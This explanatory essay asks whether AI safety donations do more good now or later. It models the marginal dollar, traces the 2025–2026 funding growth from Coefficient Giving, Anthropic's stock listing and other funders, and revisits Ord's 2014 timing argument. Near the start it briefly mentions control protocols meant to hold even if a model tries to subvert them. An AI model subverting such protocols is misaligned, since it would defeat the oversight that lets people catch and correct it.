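# Do AI Safety Giving Opportunities Get Better or Worse over Time?

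## What does it mean for giving opportunities to improve or worsen?

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse it or because it acts in ways its developers never intended. Charitable donors fund much of the work done outside AI companies and governments, and they have to decide when to give. Someone with $100,000 can donate it this year, or invest it and give more later. The better choice depends partly on investment returns and partly on whether a dollar will do more or less for AI safety in a few years than it does today.

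Donors usually ask whether giving opportunities, meaning projects or organisations that could use more money now, get better or worse over time. The question is easy to misunderstand, because the most exciting project in a field can improve while the options open to an ordinary donor get worse.

### What the money buys, and who gives it

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest grantmaker, lists examples of its grants in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published under its old name, Open Philanthropy. Some grants funded technical research, such as Redwood Research's work on protocols meant to keep working even if a model tries to subvert them. Others funded evaluations, which test what a model can do. Cybench, built by Percy Liang at Stanford University, covers cybersecurity risks, and LAB-Bench covers biological ones. Evaluators now run both on new models before release.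 Policy grants went to think tanks such as RAND and the Center for New American Security, which have studied controls built into AI chips and ways to prevent the theft of trained models.

The rest went to field-building, which means training, recruiting and organising people rather than paying directly for research or policy. MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. BlueDot Impact has taught more than 4,500 people in online courses. Field-building is especially relevant to the timing of giving, because a course that runs this year leads to research or policy work only in later years.

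In the United States, tax law also limits which donations can fund which policy work. Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3), an ordinary charity, but the IRS, the US tax authority, can revoke its tax exemption if it lobbies too much. Lobbying here means trying to influence legislation, not decisions by executive agencies or courts, so advice to a federal regulator does not count towards the limit. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may make lobbying its main activity, according to the IRS, and may do some election work as long as that stays secondary. Donors cannot deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4), and *Tax-Exempt Organizations and Permissible Political Activities*, from the University of Texas at Austin, adds that these groups have only restricted access to foundation grants. So foundations and individual donors can have quite different giving opportunities in the same year.

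The *AI safety funder bulletin* compiles estimates for eleven funders, in which Coefficient Giving accounts for about 70% of the money given in 2025. Most of Coefficient Giving's share comes from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures. The figures are best guesses with some double counting, but Coefficient Giving's lead is too large for that to matter much. Smaller funders include donor advisers such as Longview Philanthropy, which designs giving strategies for wealthy people; the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which spends the money of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn; the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools several donors' money to fill urgent gaps; and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects. Individual donors range from people giving a few hundred dollars to employees of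 AI companies with large shareholdings they cannot yet sell.

### The best, the average and the marginal opportunity

Suppose four projects each need $1 million and would produce 10, 6, 3 and 1 units of good. Other donors have $2 million in total and choose well, so they fund the first two. The best opportunity is worth 10 units and the average funded one is worth 8, but a new donor with another $1 million can do no better than the project worth 3. That donor is spending marginal dollars, meaning the next dollars given beyond what everyone else will give.

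The following year someone founds a fifth project, worth 20. The original four need another million each, and the other donors raise their spending to $4 million. The best opportunity has doubled in value and the average has risen to 9.75, yet the new donor's million now funds the project worth 1. The field is flourishing, but giving opportunities have become worse for this donor. The example also shows diminishing returns, since within a single year each additional million achieves less than the one before it.

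The marginal figure is the one that matters for deciding when to give, and it is the hardest to observe. The charity evaluator GiveWell asks what an additional donation to a charity would result in, and calls this the question of "room for more funding." Its staff point out that the answer can differ from the use a charity officially assigns to a gift, and that charities almost never say they have enough money. A donation's counterfactual impact is what it changes compared with what would have happened without it. If a large foundation would have paid for a project anyway, a small donor who pays first has mostly saved the foundation money.

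*Stop asking “how good is this” to decide between donation opportunities*, by an adviser to AI safety donors, explains that when the adviser's team finds something far above its usual standard, it keeps directing money there until another dollar would do no more good there than elsewhere on its list. A donor who insists on the most exciting recommendation therefore just displaces another donor, who moves to the next item. Large funders can fund such projects very quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a $10 million initial grant, approved 12 days after the first conversation, to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that would draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

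Every reachable dollar has the same value only where money can flow freely between projects. *Stop asking how good is this* accounts for legal limits on individual gifts to political candidates. Where the law caps each donor's gift to a candidate at about $7,000, the number of donors limits how much the candidate can raise, so a person's first $50,000 or so of political giving each year is worth substantially more than the rest. The paper also uses separate standards for different kinds of money, and by those standards a dollar of direct US political donations does roughly four times as much good as a dollar to a 501(c)(3). That ratio is one team's judgement, and nobody can check it against outcomes.

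Coefficient Giving makes a stronger claim about segmented margins. It says it can typically point outside donors to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. It gives several reasons. Good Ventures chooses not to fund some good groups, such as conservative policy organisations. Advocates often need funders who match their politics or region. Many grantees want only a minority of their budget from any one funder, so each outside dollar can lead Good Ventures to give about one more. Coefficient Giving was trying to recruit donors when it wrote this, and its advice is for people giving at least $250,000 a year. Still, it knows its own marginal grant better than anyone, and its reasons are plausible.

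A visible funding gap, however, is little evidence of how much good an extra donation would do. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that millions would sit unspent for lack of staff, and a commenter responded by naming five organisations that could absorb an extra $10 million. The grantmaker replied that a good organisation may lack money because it wants other funders, because it is waiting for staff to review its plans, or because more money would do some good but not enough to meet the foundation's standard. A small donor can do a lot of good in the first two cases, but the third is a case of ordinary diminishing returns.

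### The two views

Some donors and researchers expect later donations to do more good. They argue that the field is still working out what helps, and that better AI systems will give safety researchers better tools and more realistic things to study. They also expect grantees to build track records that donors can judge them by, and openings for new laws to appear. Recent experience gives this view some support. In 2025, Coefficient Giving reported many more concrete opportunities than shortly before, and credited new AI capabilities, a larger pool of qualified researchers and greater political appetite. Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson take the argument furthest in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast conversation about research in progress. They make the case for spending most philanthropic money during the "intelligence explosion",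 a period in which AI systems would rapidly speed up AI research. By then, a donor who waited might have 10 to 100 times as much money, and could hire AI workers instead of scarce human ones. MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

Other donors expect money given later to do less good. They argue that the best projects get funded first, and that new donors, many of them enriched by AI companies, will soon compete to fund whatever is left. Early funding also determines which organisations exist and which have grown enough to matter when a crisis comes. Coefficient Giving holds that money received today is worth more than money received in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, by staff at the open grantmaking platform Manifund, reports MacAskill's draft estimate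 that a large donor might want to give about 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, and suggests 30–50% instead.

The two views conflict less than they appear to, because opportunities can have improved up to 2026 and still worsen afterwards. Coefficient Giving's two posts together imply something close to this.

### A formula for the marginal dollar

A short formula shows what the two sides would have to disagree about:

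**m = (A / p) × (F / (p × K))^(−n)**

- **m** is the value of the marginal dollar in a given year.
- **A** is the usefulness of a unit of work done that year, where a unit might be one researcher working for a year with the computing power they need.
- **p** is the price of that unit.
- **F** is everything donors spend on the field that year.
- **K** is absorptive capacity, or how much the field's people and organisations can use well in a year. K counts units of work, so p × K is the same capacity in dollars.
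- **n** is the strength of diminishing returns.

The first part, A / p, is the value of a dollar before any crowding, because a dollar pays for 1/p units of work, each worth A. The second part adjusts for crowding. If donors spend exactly what the field can use well, F equals p × K, the bracket equals 1, and the marginal dollar is worth A / p. If they spend twice that, the bracket equals 2, and the marginal dollar loses half its value with n = 1, about 29% with n = 0.5, and nothing with n = 0.

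Returns can also rise, which would make n negative over some range. *Returns functions and funding gaps* includes one contributor's observation that an organisation expecting a large sum can take risks it would otherwise avoid, whereas small unexpected gifts tend to pay for the least valuable thing on its list. For a whole field with many donors, a positive n seems the safer assumption.

The waiting rule follows directly. A dollar given now is worth m(this year). A dollar invested for a year at return r becomes 1 + r dollars, each worth m(next year). So a donor should wait only if

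**(1 + r) × m(next year) > m(this year).**

The break-even return, the investment return at which waiting a year does as much good as giving now, is therefore m(this year) / m(next year) − 1.

The return needed to justify waiting can be very high. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, jefftk (2025), an individual donor, imagines a charity that will receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. A $100,000 donation would make up 9% of the charity's funding this year but only 1% next year. If n = 1 and nothing else changes, the formula implies that a marginal dollar will be worth a tenth as much next year, so the break-even return is 900%. With n = 0.5, it is about 216%. If the charity's capacity also grew tenfold, a marginal dollar would be worth the same in both years, and any positive return would justify waiting.

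The formula organises the argument and is not an estimate. A has no agreed unit, n is a guess, and a single K covers both a lobbying campaign and a mathematics institute, which can be crowded at different times. The formula also treats each year separately, whereas published spending models calculate a whole schedule of giving at once.

### Where the disagreement lies

Under this formula, people who disagree about timing must disagree about how F, K, A or p will change, about the value of n or r, or about what the donor knows.

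Manifund's reply depends mostly on total funding. Its staff suggest, as a simple model, that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of all philanthropic funding. For a small gift, this is the formula with n = 1 and A and K held fixed. On that model, if a donor's investments grow tenfold and everyone else's spending does too, waiting gains nothing. Manifund expects waiting to turn out worse than that, because wealthy people who have not started giving hold the same AI stocks. In its illustration, a billion dollars is half of this year's funding, but after growing tenfold it is 1% of a trillion-dollar year. Total funding has then risen 500-fold, so even with n = 0.5 the donor who waits has less than half the impact, and waiting is better only if n is below about 0.37. These figures are invented and deliberately extreme, but they show that large investment returns alone do not make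 waiting better.

Waiting to give could still be the better choice if K grows quickly enough. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the discussion's organisers warn that money will come in "faster than anyone can currently absorb", which would mean F growing faster than K. If AI systems can do the work of researchers and managers, K could grow about as fast as F, and the crowding would disappear. MacAskill himself worries that this may not happen, because learning to give well might depend on real-world experience that comes one step at a time and that no amount of AI labour could speed up. Next year's K also depends on this year's F, which favours giving now, since today's grants train the people and build the organisations that later money will need. MacAskill accepts that this preparatory spending will often look like the best option. Manifund replies that ordinary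 giving to AI safety is already quite similar to it.

The usefulness of work, A, rises if researchers learn which problems matter or if a policy window opens, meaning a limited period in which a law that was out of reach becomes possible. It falls if the decisions that matter have already been made. Expected usefulness also depends on AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will be able to transform the economy and research. Suppose there is a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within the year and leaves nothing useful for safety money to fund. The expected marginal value of giving next year is then 10% lower, and the donor needs an extra return of about 11% to make up for it. MacAskill and Davidson reject the premise, since they do not think donors must have spent everything by the time such systems arrive. A long wait could also raise or lower the usefulness of work. Forethought's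 *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* considers a scenario in which full automation of AI research comes only by 2045. In that scenario, the safety community has twenty more years to gain understanding and money, but perhaps few great ways left to spend the money.

Rising prices have two opposing effects. If salaries and computing power become more expensive, each dollar buys less work, but so does everyone else's, which leaves the field less crowded. When n = 1, the two effects cancel. When n is below 1, a price rise makes the marginal dollar less valuable, and a fall in prices, which AI labour might bring, makes it more valuable.

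The formula leaves out the donor's knowledge. If two young research groups look identical today, but one will turn out to be worth 4 units per dollar and the other nothing, a gift now is worth 2 units per dollar on average. A donor who waits a year and can then tell them apart gets 4, unless other donors, who can also tell them apart by then, have already given the good group all it can use. Someone also has to fund the groups in the meantime, or there will be no results to learn from.

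## How much money is reaching AI safety, and what does it do to the marginal dollar?

Philanthropic funding for AI safety roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, and much more may follow now that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has listed on the stock market. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

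Large grants are spent over several years, so spending lags behind commitments. Coefficient Giving recently approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, $68 million over three. The Redwood and Epoch grants total about $138 million, but spread evenly they come to about $58 million a year. Spending is therefore rising more slowly than commitments, and it will probably keep rising for a while even if new commitments level off.

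### The other funders

Some of the smaller funders are growing faster than Coefficient Giving. The estimates for eleven funders that gave Coefficient Giving about 70% of the 2025 total also include forecasts for 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M |
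| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20M |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M |
| BlueDot Impact | none | $4M |

The compiler gives a single figure for each of the remaining two, $10 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and $3 million for the Long-Term Future Fund. If those figures hold for both years, the total rises from about $550 million to about $1.8 billion, or 3.2 times as much.

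Some of the forecasts are rough. The compiler estimated Longview's 2026 total by doubling what it had moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes this year, and the $250 million forecast for its AI giving is a guess. That giving also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so not all of it is AI safety money. Without the OpenAI Foundation, total funding still grows 2.8-fold.

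The table lists Coefficient Giving at $400 million for 2025, while its own figure is $351 million. Coefficient Giving counted technical safety, security and field-building. The table's compiler added up the published grants from two Coefficient Giving funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general, and could not count unpublished grants. The compiler's total probably includes policy grants and a few that have little to do with AI, and these seem to outweigh the unpublished grants it leaves out. By either count, Coefficient Giving's grantmaking grew between 2.5 and 3 times in a year.

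### What a tripling does to the marginal dollar

Suppose total spending on the field triples over a year while its absorptive capacity doubles, and the usefulness and price of a unit of work stay the same. Spending relative to capacity is then 1.5 times what it was. With n = 1, the marginal dollar is worth 1/1.5, or two thirds, of its old value. A donor who waits needs $1.50 next year to do as much good as $1 this year, so the break-even return is 50%.

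If capacity also triples, the marginal dollar keeps its value and the break-even return is zero. The result depends heavily on how fast capacity grows:

| Capacity grows to | Marginal dollar, n = 1 | Break-even return, n = 1 | Break-even return, n = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (no growth) | 33% of old value | 200% | 73% |
| 2× | 67% | 50% | 22% |
| 3× | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4× | 133% | −25% | −13% |

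A negative break-even return means that a donor could lose some of the money while waiting and still do as much good as by giving now. So a donor can learn very little from total funding alone, and tripling it can make giving opportunities better or worse.

### Is capacity keeping pace?

Nobody measures absorptive capacity directly. The best evidence comes from grantmakers, who mostly describe a shortage of staff. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main thing stopping it from doing more. JulianHazell (2026), who had just left Coefficient Giving after two and a half years as a grantmaker, estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time. He calls this a low-confidence estimate that took him 20 minutes. If it is about right, $1.8 billion works out to $30–60 million per grantmaker per year.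 That fits the claim in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new hire would move more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million.

JulianHazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund get rejected or delayed because nobody had time to evaluate them. Coefficient Giving closed an open call for AI governance proposals, partly to free staff for finding founders and designing new projects. It also extended the deadline of its spring 2026 hiring round because too few people had applied.

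Because foundations have too few grantmakers, some of their money sits unspent while projects that need it wait. Adding a dollar to a large foundation's budget may therefore do little for a year. A donor who already knows a good project and can fund it directly can do much more with that dollar, and has a reason to give now, before the foundations hire enough people to catch up.

Marcus Abramovitch, commenting on the same post, doubted that grantmakers are in short supply. He extrapolated an older estimate to get about 1,400 people working on AI safety and assumed about 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. He thought one grantmaker should be able to handle more than that, especially since many of those workers are at AI companies or in government and need no grants, and since renewals for well-known groups need little review. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was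 probably too low, that the better comparison is with the number of people who could work on AI safety if funded, and that creating new organisations takes far more time than reviewing applications. Abramovitch was unconvinced, and argued that if grantmakers have more money than good places to put it, perhaps some of them should do the work themselves.

Abramovitch's last point matters most to a donor. If reviewers are scarce, good projects are waiting and money still does a lot of good once it reaches them. If good projects are scarce, each extra dollar does less good, whoever gives it.

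There is also evidence for the second kind of shortage. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* lists projects that Coefficient Giving wants but has nobody to run, including a credible scorecard of AI companies and specialised outside auditors. It counts dozens of such gaps. A footnote names available founders as a second bottleneck, though grantmakers can find more founders by spending more time looking. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* tries to do this at scale through a public call for people to start AI safety organisations, with talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. Its organisers write that "top talent is the bottleneck to progress". The bounty implies that Coefficient Giving has money for more projects than it can find people to lead.

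Some organisations, however, are absorbing a great deal of money. Epoch AI's new grant is more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four years, and raises its yearly funding from that source to at least 2.7 times the earlier average. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, so in this case capacity is keeping up with money. But Coefficient Giving chose Epoch as a success to show its donors and applicants, and a typical grantee probably cannot triple in size without trouble.

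Each grantmaker is also handling more money. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides its main investigator, and investigations are shorter. JulianHazell wrote in June that, as far as he could tell, funders across the field were asking for less rigorous investigations than a year earlier. These changes let funders give out more money. Whether funders can also use more money well depends on how much the dropped checks improved their decisions, and it is too early to know because most of the 2026 grants have barely started.

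Capacity has clearly grown in 2026, but probably by less than funding. It seems reasonable to guess that capacity has doubled, which would put the break-even return for waiting from 2025 to 2026 somewhere between 22% and 50%, though a donor who thinks the new organisations are as good as the old ones could defend a return near zero.

### The Anthropic money

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading and closed at $87.64 on 23 November (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Three pools of charitable money depend on Anthropic's share price.

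In the best-known pledge, Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued this pledge at $37.8 billion in March, based on a $380 billion company valuation and a rough estimate of the founders' holdings. In October, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, used the last private share price and got $79.4 billion. At the listing price, the pledge is worth about $112 billion. A rise like this would have nearly offset the loss from crowding for a donor whose savings were in Anthropic shares, even if capacity had not grown. Few other donors earned returns close to that.

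Anthropic told investors that the pledges are voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not decided when or to whom they will give. They also cannot sell their shares freely for up to a year after the listing, though they may be able to sell some after about 180 days.

Employees are the second pool. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for every share that longer-serving employees pledge and one for every share that newer staff pledge. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock and that the company's match would add about $53 billion, both at $95 a share. Most of these holders may not sell during a lock-up of up to 180 days, so many cannot sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027. After that, the money can still sit in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no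 annual payout requirement.

The third pool is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company, or about $74 billion at the 23 November price. It may do little for independent AI safety work. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic says its safety research will stay inside the company and the fund is meant for other kinds of giving. The only use Anthropic has named is AI's effect on jobs, and it has ruled out lobbying and political donations.

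It is very hard to say how much of this money will reach AI safety. Transformer, a news outlet whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that many Anthropic staff are close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to donate where it does the most good. Nearly 30 of them registered for one effective altruism conference in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. But effective altruists also give heavily to malaria prevention and animal welfare. According to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, at least one Anthropic co-founder plans to donate to a children's savings programme backed by the Trump administration.

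Rich people also tend to give slowly. David Callahan, the editor of *Inside Philanthropy*, told Transformer that many of the very rich give little early on, though he expects Anthropic's founders to keep their promise eventually. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their money. Adam Nash expects this generation to give faster, but he has a commercial interest in saying so because he runs Daffy, which provides donor-advised funds to Anthropic's employees. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI is worth about $130 billion, and its giving on AI in 2026 is forecast to be only about 0.2% of that.

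In a widely shared calculation, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that intended giving to all causes from the leading US AI firms could be $37 billion or more a year. This is a rough figure for intentions, but it gives a sense of scale. If 1% of it went to AI safety, the field's funding would rise by about a fifth from its 2026 level. At 5%, funding would double. At 20%, it would be about five times as large, and with n = 1 and no growth in capacity, the marginal dollar would lose 80% of its value. The percentage that goes to AI safety matters more here than the firms' exact stock prices.

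Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, says it is already scaling up, partly to get organisations ready for the new donors. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that "we want to spend faster in response to these trends". Staff time limits how far it can do this. Without that limit, it would shift spending earlier until a marginal dollar did about as much good this year as next, after allowing for investment returns, and other donors would gain little from careful timing. Because of the limit, donors who can find good projects on their own still have some of the advantage of giving before the new money arrives.

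That advantage also depends on the money arriving. Organisations that had counted on the Future Fund of the FTX Foundation, the charity of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, lost promised grants when his exchange collapsed in 2022. A fall in Anthropic's share price or donors changing their minds could have a similar effect on a field that had expanded in expectation of the money, even though Anthropic has real revenue and FTX collapsed because of fraud.

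Suppose capacity doubles next year whether or not the new money arrives, because organisations are already hiring. If the money arrives and spending triples, the marginal dollar falls to two thirds of its value, as before. If it doesn't arrive and spending stays flat, there will be twice as much good work to fund with the same money, so with n = 1 in the formula the marginal dollar doubles in value. The marginal dollar's expected value is therefore lower next year than this year only if there is more than a 75% chance that the money arrives. A donor who is less sure than that, and who can hold money safely, has a decent reason to keep some back. Because of the timing of the lock-ups, a donor deciding in late 2026 will know a lot more by the summer of 2027.

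### Do outside donors still have better options than the largest funder?

The claim that outside donors can find grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grant dates from October 2025, when Coefficient Giving was recruiting donors. Coefficient Giving has not published the calculation behind it.

One of its arguments was that AI safety is underfunded as a whole. It put philanthropic spending on climate change at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times the AI safety total for 2024. The same climate figure is only five to eight times the more recent AI safety total of $1.8 billion. More importantly, underfunding raises the value of Good Ventures' dollars as well as outside dollars, so it cannot explain why an outside dollar would be worth several times more.

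The matching argument is stronger, but it works only if the matched grantee is better than Good Ventures' marginal grant. An outside dollar can bring in another from Good Ventures, but that second dollar would otherwise have gone to the marginal grant. Suppose the matched grantee produces v times as much good per dollar as that grant. The outside dollar adds v, and the Good Ventures dollar adds v instead of 1, so the total gain is 2v − 1. If v is 1, the match adds nothing. A multiplier of 2 requires a v of 1.5, and a multiplier of 5 requires a v of 3. Coefficient Giving's range is believable if Good Ventures is turning down, or holding back from, grantees that are considerably better than its last grant. That was plausible in 2025 for the conservative policy groups it chose not to fund and for organisations that would not take more of its money.

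Whether outside money still has a "2 to 5 times" advantage depends on which kind of money has grown faster. On the eleven-funder estimates, Coefficient Giving's total rose about 2.5 times from 2025 to 2026, while everyone else's rose about fivefold, from about $150 million to about $790 million. If outside money goes where Good Ventures does not, and if capacity has grown at the same rate in both parts of the field, then with n = 1 the outside advantage has halved to roughly 1 to 2.5 times. Leaving out the OpenAI Foundation, which is unlikely to fund many of the same groups, gives 1.4 to 3.5 times. These numbers are crude and depend on the assumption that new outside donors are filling the gaps Coefficient Giving had in mind, which some of them probably are not.

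Another of Coefficient Giving's reasons has weakened. It admitted that in 2024 it had been slow to see that more capable models made technical safety research more valuable, and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of that work. Coefficient Giving is now putting hundreds of millions into the area, so an outside donor is less likely to find an obvious gap.

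The advantage has not disappeared, though. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 piece by a grantmaker, said that money from other funders was still scarcer than Coefficient Giving's.

The Anthropic money will not end that scarcity everywhere, because some groups cannot take it and others are unlikely to get it. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism currently turns down personal gifts from employees of companies that develop the most advanced models. Transformer says it is reasonable to suspect that organisations such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, will get little money from the sale of Anthropic shares. Lobbying groups may also stay short of money, because many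 large donors cannot fund them freely. The coming funding is therefore a much weaker reason to hurry for a donor who has no ties to the AI industry and is choosing among groups like these.

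## Are the best opportunities taken first?

Crowding is only one reason to expect early money to do more. Advocates of giving now also argue that researchers solve the easiest problems first, that a first grant can determine whether a project starts, and that organisations and people need years to become useful, however much money is available later.

### Ord's essay on timing

The debate predates most of the field. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked when an hour of work on existential risks does the most good. These are risks that threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Ord wrote about labour, but most of his reasoning also applies to the money that pays for it.

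Ord's main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. He imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may learn that AI was not the most serious risk, that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, that regulation mattered more than research, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. If she had started later, she could have made a better choice of what to work on.

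Three kinds of work, however, are more valuable when done early. Course setting means checking whether a field is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it, which helps more the sooner it happens. Self-improvement means any lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep, such as a degree, better management or a lower risk that an organisation collapses. The earlier someone makes the gain, the longer they benefit from it. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, through investment, fundraising or recruiting. Ord thought an hour of recruiting early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later, but only until the movement had reached the people who were easiest to interest and levelled off. He also warned that fast growth could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

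Ord was least sure about serial depth as a reason to start early. Some work comes in stages that cannot overlap, just as the tenth floor of a skyscraper cannot go up before the ninth. If research needs many such stages, hiring extra people at the end cannot make up for a late start. But the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most, so he doubted serial depth could justify starting decades ahead.

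He concluded that the best time to act depends on the kind of work. He guessed that specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction could have ten times the value it would have later. He made exceptions for early research that showed whether a risk was real, earned the subject academic respect or gave a movement something to form around.

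The guesses also depended on how long Ord expected to wait. He relied on a survey of experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. If a movement grows 20% a year, the return on recruiting is about a hundredfold over 25 years, ninefold over twelve years, and two and a half times over five years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, roughly twelve years away, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years.

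Ord's 2014 plan was to focus on growth and direction for a decade, then do more of the direct research in later decades. By that schedule, the time for mostly preparing is over. Nearsightedness is also a weaker objection to direct research now, because researchers can test the kinds of systems they worry about.

### Do easy problems make early money better?

Ord's list leaves out the most common argument for giving early, that the easiest problems get solved first. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on Ord's essay argued that in a growing field, anyone who starts sooner does a larger share of the total work. Another replied that whoever takes the easy problems leaves harder ones for everyone else, so the two effects should cancel out.

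The reply holds in a simple case. Imagine ten research problems that cost the same to solve and are worth 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. Researchers start with the most valuable, and existing funding will pay for six problems before advanced AI arrives. If a donor pays for the problem worth 10 today, the researchers who would have solved it take the one worth 9 instead, everyone after them moves down a place, and the field solves seven problems rather than six. The donation has added the seventh problem, which is worth 4. A donor who waits three years and then pays for one more problem also adds the seventh.

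Early money does more when an opportunity would otherwise disappear, or when a result stays useful in every later year. A young researcher who gets no grant may take another job and never come back. Solving one problem may help solve others, or attract people who would not otherwise have joined the field. The forum commenter accepted that early work matters more if a field's growth depends on what it has already done, but doubted that AI safety grows this way.

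The formula for the marginal dollar gives each year its own capacity, so it assumes that opportunities renew every year and that any left unused are lost. That describes hiring and lobbying fairly well. Research problems are more like a single list that lasts until someone works through it. Whether a dollar is spent in a quiet year or a crowded one, it ends up funding one more problem at the end of that list, so the break-even return is close to zero. Very high break-even returns, such as the 900% for a charity whose income is about to grow tenfold, apply only where unused opportunities expire.

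The supply of strong recruits may also run down. A researcher who had attended the fourth and eighth cohorts of the MATS training programme guessed that quality had slipped slightly between them, though the fourth had included more very weak people. The researcher was commenting on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a November 2025 post by someone who helps run MATS. Another commenter suggested that quality might slip because people who had cared about AI safety for years had already applied to the earliest rounds.

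The post argued otherwise. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and its measures of technical ability rose throughout. Critics answered that these measures capture skill at machine learning, not understanding of the risks. Both sides could be right if the most committed people came first and the strongest programmers came later.

### What a year's delay costs

Starting late reduces total output most for an organisation that would have kept growing. For example, a new organisation might produce 1 unit of useful work in its first year and 50% more each year after that, until a fixed deadline when its work stops mattering. If it starts five years before the deadline, it produces 1 + 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.4 + 5.1, or about 13.2 units. If it starts four years before, it produces 8.1. Starting a year later removes the last and most productive year, so the organisation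 loses a fifth of its time but 38% of its output. If it can never produce more than 3 units a year, it loses 28%.

| Growth per year | Most it can produce in a year | Years to deadline | Output if it starts now | Output if it starts a year late | Loss | Break-even return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | no limit | 5 | 13.2 | 8.1 | 38% | 62% |
| 50% | 3 | 5 | 10.8 | 7.8 | 28% | 39% |
| 20% | no limit | 5 | 7.4 | 5.4 | 28% | 39% |
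| none | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 3 | 10 | 25.8 | 22.8 | 12% | 13% |

The break-even returns are based on the assumption that a donor who waits can use the investment gains to start a proportionally larger organisation. With only five years available, a year's delay causes a 20% loss even for an organisation that never grows, so much of the loss comes from the short deadline. With ten years and a limit on size, the loss is only 12%.

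It's hard to tell whether 50% is a realistic growth rate. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of technical AI safety organisations has grown 24% a year and their staff 21% a year, while non-technical organisations and staff have both grown about 30%. But the published tables give only one staff figure per organisation, with no history, so the staff curves seem mainly to track when new groups appeared and are little help in judging how fast a single group grows. The counts are also rough. The analysis lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, but a member of the centre put the number at about 18.

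Still, an early start may not guarantee size, since some newer groups in the tables are larger than older ones. Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, which works on theory, both date from 2021, and the analysis puts them at about 10 and 4 staff in 2025. METR dates from 2023 and had 31, and Goodfire dates from 2024 and had 29. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The older groups may have chosen to stay small.

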